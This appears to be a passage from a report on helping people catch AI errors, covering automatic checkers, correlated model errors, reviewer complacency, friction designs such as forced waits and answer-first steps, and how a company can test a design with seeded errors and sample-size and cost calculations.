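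A tool can also reduce reviewers' work by showing them which answers they can skip. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested this on six financial services tasks, including copying terms from fund documents, checking whether balances add up and summarising filings. Four tasks used documents that a program generated from known answers, and two used real filings. Four AI models did each task in three ways. The target was for no more than 1% of the items in the output to still be wrong after human review.

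The plain version of the tool only did the task. The second version also cited a passage and gave a confidence level for each item, and it could decline to answer. The third did all of this, then checked its work against the source and corrected it. For the second and third versions, Ahuja used half the cases to find a confidence level above which reviewers could skip items, and tested that level on the other half.

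| Version | Output people must review | Setups that stayed within 1% | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 s |
| Citations and stated confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 s |
| The same, plus self-checking | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 s |

Ahuja describes self-checking as the only version that exceeded the error limit, but the version without it also exceeded the limit in 3 of 20 setups. A difference of one failure is too small to rank the two versions. The stronger argument against self-checking is that it took 2.3 times as long as the plain version without making the answers more accurate.

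The 100% for the plain version follows from the method, which allows items to be skipped only on the basis of stated confidence. A real firm could also decide what to skip by type of task. Every model copied fixed fields from the synthetic documents without error, while accuracy on checking balances was about 80%. Stated confidence was a weak guide to which items were correct. With citations and confidence, a correct item had a 63% chance of receiving a higher confidence than a wrong one, compared with 50% if confidence were assigned at random. For summaries of real filings, the figure was 52%.

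The calculation also assumes that reviewers correct every error in what they read. The plain tool got 3.8% of items wrong. Reviewers who caught only 30% of those errors would leave 2.7% of items wrong even after reading everything, well above the limit.

### When the checker makes the same mistake

A second model often shares the first one's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The overlap was greater for models from the same company, and also for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Better models may therefore not be more independent checkers.

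Using an AI checker from another company doesn't reliably prevent shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that errors were about as correlated between AI judges from different providers as between judges from the same provider.

A checker that reads source passages depends less on its memory, but two checkers can still misread the same passage. Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 recheck the cardiology flags using the same passages, and it repeated 113 of the smaller model's 235 errors. If the system had flagged a claim only when both models refuted it, 61% of its flags would have been right instead of 47%, but it would have missed 50 of the 284 true hallucinations.

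The second model was more useful for choosing which accepted claims a person should read. GPT-5.4 disputed 11 of 300 accepted claims, and the physician found errors in three of them. A group of 89 claims that both models accepted contained two errors. At those rates, a person who read only the 11 disputed claims would find about a third of the errors in all 300.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested how many of 150 planted errors pairs of reviews could find in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper model from another company did no better than Opus reviewing its own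 work.

### When the source is wrong

A claim can pass an automatic check and still be false if the source is wrong. In the cardiology audit, 37 flags came from differences between versions of a guideline. If a hospital's system still held the old version, it would pass outdated advice and flag the current recommendation.

False records can also get into the databases that citation checkers use. Xu and colleagues describe a supposed 2018 paper on hardware security that appears in Google Scholar only because other papers cite it. They found no copy of it, and it isn't in the journal's archives. A checker that accepts the Google Scholar record as proof would pass a citation to the 2018 paper, and each new citation would make that paper look more genuine.

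Ahuja found a similar problem in the test's own answer key. In one case, a client's figures fell below every legal threshold for a category, but the key recorded them as meeting the thresholds. Two models lost marks for the right answer, and a third appeared perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. Every automatic check passed, and Ahuja discovered the error only after noticing that a result looked implausible.

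### When people check less

Fahn and Li argue that people put less effort into checking once they believe a system has already done it. Two experiments, neither involving chatbot answers, suggest that this happens. In the first, *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while others were led to believe that a robot had already inspected the boards and marked the defects. The marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, but after that five defects were left unmarked.

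Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, while students working alone found 4.2. Both groups spent about the same time on each board and looked at about as much of it. The researchers think the students who worked after the robot looked less attentively. If so, a deployer who measures only how long reviewers spend on each answer could miss the effect. The study was small, and the result was barely statistically significant.

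In the second experiment, reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) gave 29 software developers programs with planted problems. The developers did some reviews from scratch and started others from a GPT-4 review that listed an average of 42% of the problems. Both kinds of review found a median of 50%. Developers with the AI review mostly looked at the lines it mentioned and found hardly any other planted problems. They also saved no time, because they had to check the AI's comments.

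Whether a checker still reduces errors depends on how well its human readers caught errors before they had it. Suppose a program catches 40 of 100 wrong answers, about the rate in the cardiology audit, and the errors it misses are no harder for people to spot than the rest. The table shows how many errors get through if readers work as carefully as before, if their detection rate falls by the same proportion as the students' did (about 22%), or if they stop checking.

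| Reader's detection rate alone | No program | Program, same care | Program, less care | Program, no human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70 | 42 | 46 | 60 |
| 80% | 20 | 12 | 23 | 60 |

The program helps a weaker reader even if that reader stops checking. If a stronger reader becomes even modestly less attentive, the result is slightly worse than with no program. Deployers with skilled reviewers therefore have the most reason to follow a suggestion by Tufano and colleagues to show the automatic review only after people have submitted their own. Showing an AI's reasons alongside its verdict does not solve this problem, since Irons and colleagues found that explanations made people accept more wrong answers.

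### Who deals with false alarms

If a chatbot shows users which claims it has flagged as possible errors, they have to work out which flags are wrong. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), people used an automatic checker on claims in data-driven articles. The checker's verdicts matched the researchers' labels 71% of the time, and the participants' own verdicts matched 76% of the time. Participants with lower data literacy were more willing to leave the whole judgement to the checker. One participant stopped using it for the rest of the session after one wrong verdict.

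Trained reviewers can handle the flags instead, but this takes a lot of time. If the 16 assistants in the study by Xu and colleagues had worked full time, each flag would have taken about an hour, partly because each was checked at least twice. Automatic correction saves this time only because nobody reviews the flags, so false alarms go unnoticed. A false alarm about a citation can also harm someone other than the user. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger point out that every flag amounts to an accusation against a named author, so they want venues to treat it as a reason for human review, not as a finding.

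None of these studies shows how well checkers work outside English. HALLMARK's main tests use English references, and the cardiology and financial tests used English documents. Checkers probably do worse in languages that models and databases cover poorly. Models make more mistakes in those languages, and a checker may mistake a real article for an invented one because the databases don't index the local journal that published it.

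When a system finds no source in the user's language, it will often have to mark a claim unverifiable. If the deployer lets such claims through, a Burmese speaker may get an answer that appears to have been checked but wasn't. Blocking them may leave the same person with no answer. Counting unverifiable claims separately for each language would at least show the deployer where the checker lacks sources.

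## Slowing users down before they accept an answer

Automatic checks miss some errors. To get users to look for them, a deployer can add *friction*, a step or delay that makes users think before accepting an answer. Users can overlook a label or leave a link unopened, but they can't skip well-designed friction. However, it slows them down on every answer it applies to, including correct ones.

### What the designs ask of users

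| The user has to | Example | How it is supposed to help |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | The answer appears after 30 seconds | The user forms a guess in the meantime and compares the answer with it |
| Answer first | The user picks an answer, then sees the AI's and may switch | A disagreement shows which answers need a closer look |
| Explain the AI's answer | The user names an assumption behind the AI's plan | Putting a step into words exposes gaps that reading misses |
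| Confirm a check | The user opens the evidence before continuing | The user can't skip the evidence out of habit |
| Contribute first | The AI writes text only after the user has stated a position | The user has ideas of their own to judge the text against |

Making users wait demands the least of them, but they can spend the time thinking about something else. Making them answer first guarantees that they have something to compare with the AI's answer, but it suits only questions that people can answer fairly quickly. A lawyer who had to do ten hours of research before seeing the AI's answer would have no use for the AI. Showing users an argument without a stated answer, as in the chickpea-jar experiment, is a milder variant.

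A confirmation step is the easiest to complete without thinking, especially if it is only a box to tick. It requires more of the user if pressing a button brings up the evidence, as in Liao and Sundar's experiment, but the experiment did not test the button on correct answers.

### The origin of cognitive forcing

Doctors used these methods before software designers did. Medical researchers use the term *cognitive forcing functions* for devices that interrupt quick intuitive judgement at the moment of decision, such as a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied them to decisions made with AI in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people in the United States photographs of meals. For each meal, participants had to choose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement of similar flavour, each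 from a list of about ten. A simulated AI made suggestions, and for a quarter of the meals it picked the wrong ingredient to remove.

Each participant used two versions of the screen. Some versions showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Three others added a forcing function: a 30-second wait, an initial choice without AI help that people could then revise, or a button they had to press to see the suggestion. One version had no AI. The table covers participants' choice of which ingredient to remove.

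| Version | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient, all meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing functions | 48% | 27% | 57% |

The three forcing functions cut overreliance by a quarter, but people who used them still did much worse on these meals than people without an AI. On the full decision, which included the replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. The three functions didn't differ significantly, so the experiment can't show which works best.

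Forcing also left overall accuracy almost unchanged. Since people did better on the meals the AI got wrong, they must have done slightly worse on the ones it got right. The published averages imply that they removed the right ingredient from about 67% of the meals the AI got right, compared with about 72% without forcing. That gap may be due to chance, but if it is real, forcing would lower overall accuracy when the AI is more reliable. If the AI were wrong on 5% of meals instead of 25%, the same success rates on each type of meal would give an overall accuracy of 65% with forcing and 69% without.

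Participants rated the forcing versions as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, but these differences could be due to chance. The more people liked and trusted a version, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. A deployer who used a satisfaction survey to choose a design could therefore pick the one that lets the most errors through. Some dislike of the forcing versions is to be expected. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an analysis of more than 100 studies which found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks.

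Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by *need for cognition*, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. In the half who enjoyed it more, forcing cut overreliance from 77% to 57%. In the other half it fell from 50% to 37%, which could be chance. The researchers warn that forcing may widen the gap between the two groups. The evidence for this is modest, because they tested each half separately and both halves found the right ingredient significantly more often with forcing. The people who enjoyed thinking more seemed to gain the most, but they were also the only group to like and trust the forcing versions significantly less.

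### Making people wait

The simplest way to slow users down is to delay the chatbot's replies. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) delayed GPT-4o's replies by 2, 9 or 20 seconds while 240 people used it for writing or advice. The length of the delay did not significantly affect how many prompts people sent or how often they copied the replies.

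The length of the wait changed people's opinion of the AI's replies. Those who waited 2 seconds rated the replies 5.76 out of 7 for thoughtfulness, compared with about 6.1 for those who waited 9 or 20 seconds, although the same model wrote them all. Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. Only 5 described using the time productively, for instance to plan their next question or reread the instructions.

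Tan and colleagues didn't count errors, and they found no significant difference in trust between the groups. Still, if a slow answer seems more considered, a delay could make a wrong answer more believable. The 30-second wait in the meal experiment may have been more useful because participants had the photograph in front of them and could make their own guess. Neither experiment tried a pause after the answer appears, before the user can copy or send it, which would at least give people something to read while they wait.

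### Questions about the AI's plan

Many AI tools now show users a plan before carrying it out, but users can approve a bad plan as easily as a bad answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions on such plans. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft that GPT-4o had produced in advance. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, that carried over into the draft.

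After a first look at the plan, one group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step. Another had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

The only significant difference in overreliance was between the question about assumptions and the what-if question, which had the highest rate, and neither differed significantly from having no question. The researchers still conclude that the assumptions question reduced overreliance most effectively. But in the paper's second analysis, which allows for differences between people and tasks, the odds of judging a plan and draft correctly were less than half as high with the assumptions question as with no question. Until the researchers explain this reversal, the experiment is poor evidence that either question helps people catch more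 errors.

Interviews with 12 other people suggest how a question might help. Some who had looked mainly at the draft went back to the plan and the source material. One didn't know how to start checking until the assumptions question led them to a step where the AI had assumed it had information the task didn't provide. But another said the what-if question interrupted their thinking.

### Friction at every turn of a conversation

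In August 2026, Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, reported a test of six frictions that apply each time a user sends a message. Their 24 participants wrote paragraphs of 50 to 80 words with each friction, with a plain chatbot and with no AI. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o. The frictions worked as follows:

- The user had to write at least 20 words, and the reply was about half as long as the prompt.
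- The user had to draft a tentative answer before the AI replied.
- The reply was readable only while the user held down four keys.
- The reply disappeared after 15 seconds, and the user had to reveal it again.
- The AI gave one sentence at a time.
- The AI asked questions and never answered any.

All six frictions increased workload and time. A paragraph took 3.15 minutes on average with the plain chatbot and about 6.6 minutes with the 20-word minimum. With each friction, writing took longer on average than it did without AI, so the tool no longer saved time on short paragraphs like these.

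Participants felt more ownership of what they wrote, and with most of the frictions they remembered it better. They recalled 38% of their text after using the plain chatbot and 78% after using the version that only asked questions. Someone who remembers a report may be more likely to notice a contradiction in it later. But Chen and Gero chose topics that needed no factual research and didn't measure whether people accepted wrong answers, so the results don't show that any of the frictions reduces errors.

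### Unlocking the AI by contributing

A gentler approach is to keep the AI available but not let it write until the user has done some thinking. Su, Rimell and colleagues tested this in *Who Thinks First* (2026) by asking 398 people to write an essay on the four-day working week from four summaries of evidence. In the version they call Engage-to-Unlock, Gemini 3.1 Pro at first acted only as a coach. It would write text once a program that checked the essay as the person typed detected a position and at least one supporting argument.

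One comparison group could have the AI write from the start, and another had no AI. A third started with the coach, but each member got the writing mode after the same amount of time as someone in the Engage-to-Unlock group, regardless of what they had written. When the mode unlocked, 63% of those who received it this way hadn't stated both a position and an argument, and 16 people hadn't written anything.

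Afterwards, everyone judged eight AI-written passages about the same evidence, without AI help. Four of the passages misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion it didn't support. The last column of the table is calculated from the published results.

| Group | Writing | Judging passages | Total | Flawed passages detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 22.6 min | 21.0 min | 43.6 min | 45% |
| AI writes from the start | 23.3 min | 22.2 min | 45.5 min | 49% |
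| Engage-to-Unlock | 28.0 min | 17.4 min | 45.4 min | 49% |
| Matched delay | 27.6 min | 20.3 min | 47.9 min | 53% |

The Engage-to-Unlock group spent almost five minutes longer writing than the group with unrestricted AI, and that much less time judging the passages. Total time and the share of flaws detected didn't differ significantly between the groups. The Engage-to-Unlock group correctly identified the type of 90% of the flaws it detected, compared with 78% for the unrestricted group.

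Su and colleagues suggest that people who let the AI write immediately put off learning the material and have to catch up when they judge the passages. That can't be the whole explanation, because the people without AI had done all the work themselves and still took 21 minutes. The coaching may have helped, since the Engage-to-Unlock group used the AI most, averaging 7.7 prompts compared with 5.4 in the matched-delay group.

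The comparison with the matched-delay group is weaker. The researchers recruited that group later, so they didn't randomly assign people to it alongside the others, and 14 of its 94 members never received their unlock because of a timer fault. The three-minute difference in judging time could reflect who took part.

The passages were also separate from the essays, so people judged texts the researchers had supplied and didn't have to decide whether to accept an answer they had asked for. The experiment shows that friction can move effort to an earlier stage without a significant increase in total time, but it gives no evidence that people then catch more errors. They may have less AI text to check, though, since AI wording made up 27% of the average Engage-to-Unlock essay, compared with 47% when the AI could write from the start.

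### The price of catching one more error

Suppose a tool gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and users catch 40% of the wrong ones. A step that takes 20 seconds per answer raises that share to 60%, so users catch 30 errors instead of 20. The step takes 20,000 seconds in total, or 2,000 seconds (33 minutes) for each extra error caught. In general, if the step takes *f* seconds, the error rate is *p* and the share caught rises by *g*, then

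cost per extra error caught = *f* / (*p* × *g*)

Users lose less time if the deployer slows them down only where errors are common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a confidence score or an automatic check can flag a fifth of the answers, and that these contain 60% of the errors.

| Answers that get the step | Wrong answers among them | Time spent | Extra errors caught | Cost per extra error caught |
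|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 50 | 20,000 s | 10 | 2,000 s |
| The riskiest 200 | 30 | 4,000 s | 6 | 667 s |
| The other 800 | 20 | 16,000 s | 4 | 4,000 s |

The targeted step is three times as efficient, but it catches four fewer errors. The bottom row shows that catching those four takes 67 minutes each. The deployer should therefore apply the step to every answer if an uncaught error wastes 200 minutes, as in the earlier examples, but only to the riskiest fifth if it wastes 30 minutes.

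As models improve, users spend more time on this step for each extra error they catch. At an error rate of 1%, applying the same step to every answer would take 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, per extra error caught.

These figures assume that friction doesn't make people reject right answers. If it led users to reject another 2% of the 950 right answers, and each took 15 minutes to replace, the time spent per extra error caught would rise from 2,000 to about 3,700 seconds when the step is added to every answer. Twenty seconds is also short compared with the extra minutes people spent in the writing experiments.

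### Interrupting only the users who aren't checking

Friction can also depend on what the user is doing instead of how risky the answer is. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of overreliance in users' behaviour. They asked 77 people to take a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip with help from a GPT-4 chatbot whose answers contained planted misinformation. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and pauses.

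People whose final work contained more of the misinformation tended to copy and paste often, skip reading the task first and keep returning to the AI's answers. Those who relied less on the misinformation read the task carefully at the start and worked more independently after verifying an answer. A tool could use such patterns to decide when to step in. For example, it could ask a question only when someone copies an answer seconds after it appears, so careful users would rarely be interrupted.

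Liu and colleagues' findings suggest that an interruption of this kind would be hard to time, though they didn't test one. Careful users pasted AI text just as users who relied too much on the AI did, but they often edited it afterwards, so a tool can't tell the two groups apart when they copy it. By the time careful users edit the text, it may be in another program. Some users who relied too much on the AI also hesitated and asked it a follow-up question before accepting the false claim. A tool that treated a follow-up question as a sign of careful checking would not interrupt them.

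### Habit and workarounds

None of these experiments lasted longer than one session of about 90 minutes, so they can't show whether people still stop to think after months of daily use. If habit halved the benefit in the earlier example, so that users caught 50% of errors instead of 60%, each extra error caught would take users twice as much time.

*Drag or Traction* (Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues, 2026), a study of six designers, provides the nearest evidence on habit. The study added friction by hiding every second word of the AI's ideas, slowing the text down or replacing the ideas with cryptic metaphors. One designer coped with the earlier kinds of friction but gave up on the metaphors, saying "This is where I would tap out". Everyone saw the metaphors last, so the cause could be tiredness or the metaphors themselves. Another designer, who had pasted the AI's text word for word when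 there was no friction, rejected every kind. Kocaballi and colleagues suspect that the people who most need friction are the least willing to accept it. Six designers are too few to establish that, but the risk is real for a deployer whose staff can switch to another chatbot, which would lack the deployer's labels and source links as well as its friction.

Other users keep using the product but work around its restrictions. To meet the 20-word minimum, one of Chen and Gero's participants padded prompts with long strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in the AI's earlier replies. When replies were hard to keep in view, people asked for shorter ones, but short summaries leave out details that a checker could have compared with a source. Su and colleagues blocked copying between their writing screen and other windows, but in ordinary use someone could unlock the writing mode by pasting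 in a position and an argument from another AI.

### Users who are short of time

A fixed delay takes up a larger share of a short check. Twenty seconds is 3% of a ten-minute check but 11% of a three-minute one. In the earlier model of checking as a search, a delay during which the user can't do any checking lowers the specialist's detection rate from 52% to 51% for a ten-minute check, and from 27% to 25% for a three-minute one. An idle wait can therefore let slightly more errors through when the user is in a hurry.

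Time pressure may also affect whether it helps users to think before consulting an AI. Su and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhi, Kumar and Lee in which early access to an AI improved critical thinking when people were short of time, but could impair it when they had enough. Requiring users to contribute before they consult the AI could therefore help a student with a free afternoon but hinder a clerk with ten minutes until a deadline.

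A step that requires writing is likely to be harder for people working in a second language, who take longer to write a 20-word prompt or a supporting argument. The program that detects the argument may also be more likely to miss one that is phrased unusually. Nine of the 107 people in the Engage-to-Unlock group never met the requirement, even though nearly all the participants had degrees. A deployer can measure how long each group of users takes to get past the step and offer those who are stuck an alternative, such as choosing a position from a list or opening the source.

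## Testing whether a design lets fewer errors through

Most of the experiments on labels, sources and friction used invented tools and paid participants, so a deployer has to test a design on its own product and users. Suppose a company's staff use an AI tool to answer questions about supplier contracts. Each answer links to the contract, and the company wants to know whether showing the relevant passage instead would let fewer errors through.

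### Setting up the comparison

The company first has to define a harmful error. A wrong notice period qualifies, because someone may miss the deadline for cancelling a contract, but a misspelt street name probably doesn't. The definition should also cover omissions and claims the contract doesn't support. If two contract specialists don't mostly agree on which answers contain harmful errors, the company should rewrite the definition before testing anyone.

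The company then mixes seeded errors with correct answers. The result depends heavily on how obvious the errors are. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had altered some of the ratings. The experts caught 29% of the ratings that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test that accounts for this by using four versions of each scientific paper, one clean and three with errors graded as subtle, clear or blatant. The clean version shows how often reviewers object to something that isn't wrong. The company could prepare its contract answers in the same way and show each user only one version.

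Errors invented for a test are often too easy to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers, but AI models found them so readily that the test was useless. Making the errors harder to find often meant deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how a key measure was calculated. The best errors for the company to plant are mistakes its own tool has made, which it can collect by auditing past answers.

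Someone also has to confirm that each seeded error is really an error. In *Tampered ML* (2026), reviewers saw an original experiment plan beside an altered one and chose the one they thought was sounder. They learned what the flaw was only after choosing, and then judged whether it was fair and consequential. If contract specialists prefer the altered answer, or consider the flaw trivial, the company should drop that item.

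Next, the company randomly assigns users to the link or the passage. It should assign people rather than single answers, because someone who sees a passage beside one answer may treat the next answer differently. It counts an answer as accepted when the user sends or saves it without correcting it. Asking whether users noticed a problem isn't enough, since the experts in *EduPanel* often recognised faulty output without changing their own ratings.

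Bo and colleagues asked people to answer before seeing the AI's answer, which shows who would have done better alone. But answering first is also a form of friction and could change the effect of the design being tested. A third group that works without the AI would provide the comparison without this problem.

The company should time every judgement, including the mistaken ones, because quick acceptances of wrong answers are part of what it wants to measure. It should then compare total minutes. In an invented example from Lijo, a tool slows people down on short tasks but speeds them up on long ones. Averaging the percentage change for each task makes the tool look 21% slower, although it reduces total working time by 10%.

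Finally, the company splits each result by expertise, language and available time. A short quiz, taken without AI before the test, can measure expertise. Available time is easier to assign than to measure, so the company could give half the users in each group three minutes per answer and the other half ten. This would also provide direct evidence on time pressure, which most existing studies lack.

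### Measures that can mislead

Overall accuracy can hide large differences in how often people accept wrong answers, as it did in Irons and colleagues' comparison of documents, passages and explanations. It is also a poor guide to how much checking a tool needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

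The rate at which users agree with an AI counts both the right answers they accept and the wrong ones. The highlighted words in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, for example, raised agreement by about six points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Even a rate that matches the AI's accuracy can mislead, because a user who accepts 70% of answers when 70% are right may still be accepting many of the wrong ones.

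Trust ratings have a similar weakness. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who trusted the AI more accepted more of its answers, with a correlation of 0.57. But a trust rating doesn't show which answers they accepted. A good design should make people trust right answers more and wrong answers less, and the two changes could leave the average rating unchanged.

Clicks show that a user opened a source, not that they read or understood it. A design can also reduce clicks for a good reason, for instance by showing the source passage on the screen.

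Users' own reports of checking are even less reliable. In the group without uncertainty scores in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, people said they had searched the internet for about 53% of questions, but the software recorded a search for 34%. Some may have searched in another window, which the software might not have recorded. Even an accurate report wouldn't show whether the search had revealed the error.

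All these measures can help explain a result. For example, if the passage doesn't reduce the number of wrong answers users accept, a log of what they opened may show whether they ignored the passage or misread it.

### How many people to test

Suppose users now accept 40% of wrong answers and the company wants to be able to detect a fall to 30%. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none (5% significance) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size (80% power). The number of judgements of wrong answers needed in each group is

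*n* = [1.96√(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.84√(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7)]² / (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 356

The 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen significance and power, and 0.35 is the average of the two acceptance rates.

If each person judges four wrong answers, 89 people would provide 356 judgements. But a person who is careless once is likely to be careless again, so four judgements from one person give less information than four from different people. If the correlation between one person's judgements is 0.2, the company needs 1.6 times as many judgements (1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2), which is 570 judgements, or about 143 people per group.

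The company may have to recruit more than that. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* assumed the same correlation when planning its sample, then excluded 83 of 275 recruits for failing screening or attention checks. At that rate, it would take about 205 recruits per group. Excluding inattentive people also makes the sample look more careful than a real product's users. A company testing its own staff should therefore count everyone it assigned to a design, including those who never looked at the passage.

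The test also needs a variety of errors. If all 143 people see the same four wrong answers, the test shows only how well the passage works for those four. Drawing each person's four at random from a pool of 40 or more would better show how well it works in general.

Without seeding, the test must be much larger. If 5% of the tool's answers are naturally wrong, each group would need about 7,120 answers to include 356 wrong ones, before any allowance for repeated judgements by one person. Someone would also have to audit the answers to find out which were wrong. At ten minutes per answer, this would take nearly 2,400 hours for both groups, and the auditors would miss some errors too.

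These numbers are for the average user. To detect the same fall among people who read contracts in a second language, the company needs 143 of them in each group. A smaller test may find no significant difference between types of user only because it has too few people. For example, *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* found no significant difference in benefit by seniority among 42 physicians, but warns against concluding that the groups benefited equally.

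### When errors are rarer than in the test

In experiments, a quarter, a third or half of the answers are often wrong, far more than in most products. This matters because people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, which is called the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

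*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change significantly. The size of the shift is uncertain because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which may mean that weaker results went unpublished.

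If the same happens with AI answers, users will miss more errors in everyday use than in the test, but they will also reject fewer right answers. Suppose users in a test catch 70% of wrong answers and reject 20% of right ones. In the standard model, users feel some doubt about each answer and reject it when the doubt passes a threshold. If rarer errors raised that threshold by half a standard deviation, users would catch about 51% of wrong answers and reject about 9% of right ones, even though they could still tell right answers from wrong ones just as well.

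Feedback seems important to the effect. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each judgement whether they had been right, probably because they kept hearing that there had been nothing to find. The paper also cites a face-matching study in which the effect appeared only with such feedback. Most users of AI tools don't get this feedback, so rarity may affect them less than these experiments suggest. A company that wants a realistic test should give participants no more feedback than its product gives users.

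In a field experiment with 290 users of a medical image-labelling app, Epping and colleagues tested how feedback affected users' judgements. The app mixed ordinary images with feedback images, which had known answers, and told users whether they had judged the feedback images correctly. In every group, 20% of the ordinary images showed cancerous cells. When 20% of the feedback images also showed them, users missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the ordinary images. When half of the feedback images showed them, users missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

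In the contract test, both groups see the same share of errors, so the comparison between designs should be more reliable than the acceptance rates. The comparison could still be wrong for a design that works mainly by making people alert, because it might help little in a test full of errors but more in daily use, where people have relaxed.

The company can make errors rarer by giving each person more right answers to judge. Each person still judges four wrong answers, so the number of people stays at 143 per group, but the sessions get longer.

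| Seeded error rate | Answers per person | Total answers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 1,144 |
| 20% | 20 | 2,860 |
| 10% | 40 | 5,720 |
| 5% | 80 | 11,440 |

Staff could judge 40 answers more easily over two weeks of ordinary work than in one sitting. The company can also begin with a run of correct answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The study had no comparison without the ten correct suggestions, so it can't show how much they contributed to the errors.

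### Stakes and field trials

Paid online participants have little to lose from accepting a wrong answer. Bo and colleagues offered a bonus of up to $0.26 for right answers, and participants earned $0.07 of it on average. An employee who misreads a contract may have to explain it to a manager, but also has other work waiting. So it is hard to say whether real users would check more or less than paid participants, and a bigger bonus may not settle the question. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, higher rewards for particular targets helped people find rare ones, but a target's frequency had a stronger effect than its reward.

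Testing the company's own staff on their usual kind of work avoids part of this problem. A field trial, in which people use the new design for real decisions, would avoid more of it. Few field trials count the errors people miss, because someone has to find those errors. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of a medical model's responses. The researchers found that cardiologists overseeing the model usually identified its hallucinations. But the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it leaves out any errors they didn't notice.

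A field trial also has to be large to detect a change in uncaught errors. If 5% of the contract tool's answers are wrong and users accept 30% of the wrong answers instead of 40%, the share of finished answers with an uncaught error falls from 2% to 1.5%. Detecting that fall by auditing finished work alone would take about 10,800 audits per group. A smaller field trial can still show how long people take and whether they look at the passage, because every answer provides a measurement. The company can use the seeded test to estimate the effect on errors and the field trial to check whether people use the passage as they did in the test.

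### Deciding whether to adopt the design

The company now has to weigh the errors prevented against the time added and the right answers lost. As before, *p* is the error rate and *L* the loss from an uncaught error. Let *a* be the fall in the share of wrong answers accepted, *t* the added time per answer, *b* the rise in the share of right answers rejected and *g* the time it takes to replace one. The new design is worthwhile when

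*p* × *a* × *L* > *t* + (1 − *p*) × *b* × *g*

The company should use the error rate from an audit of real answers for *p*, not the seeded rate. Suppose the audited rate is 5%, and the passage lowers the share of wrong answers that users accept by ten percentage points, adds 20 seconds per answer and leads users to reject an extra 1% of right answers. An uncaught error wastes 200 minutes, and replacing a right answer takes 15. Per 1,000 answers, the passage prevents five uncaught errors, which saves 1,000 minutes. The extra reading takes 333 minutes and replacing the rejected right answers takes 143, so the net saving is 524 minutes, or nearly nine hours.

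People will disagree about how many minutes it is worth spending to avoid an uncaught error, so the company should also report the number at which the decision changes. Lijo recommends this for any tool that trades time against errors. Here the passage takes up 476 minutes and prevents five errors, so it is worthwhile if avoiding an uncaught error is worth more than about 95 minutes. This is the earlier figure for minutes per extra error caught, adjusted to include the right answers lost.

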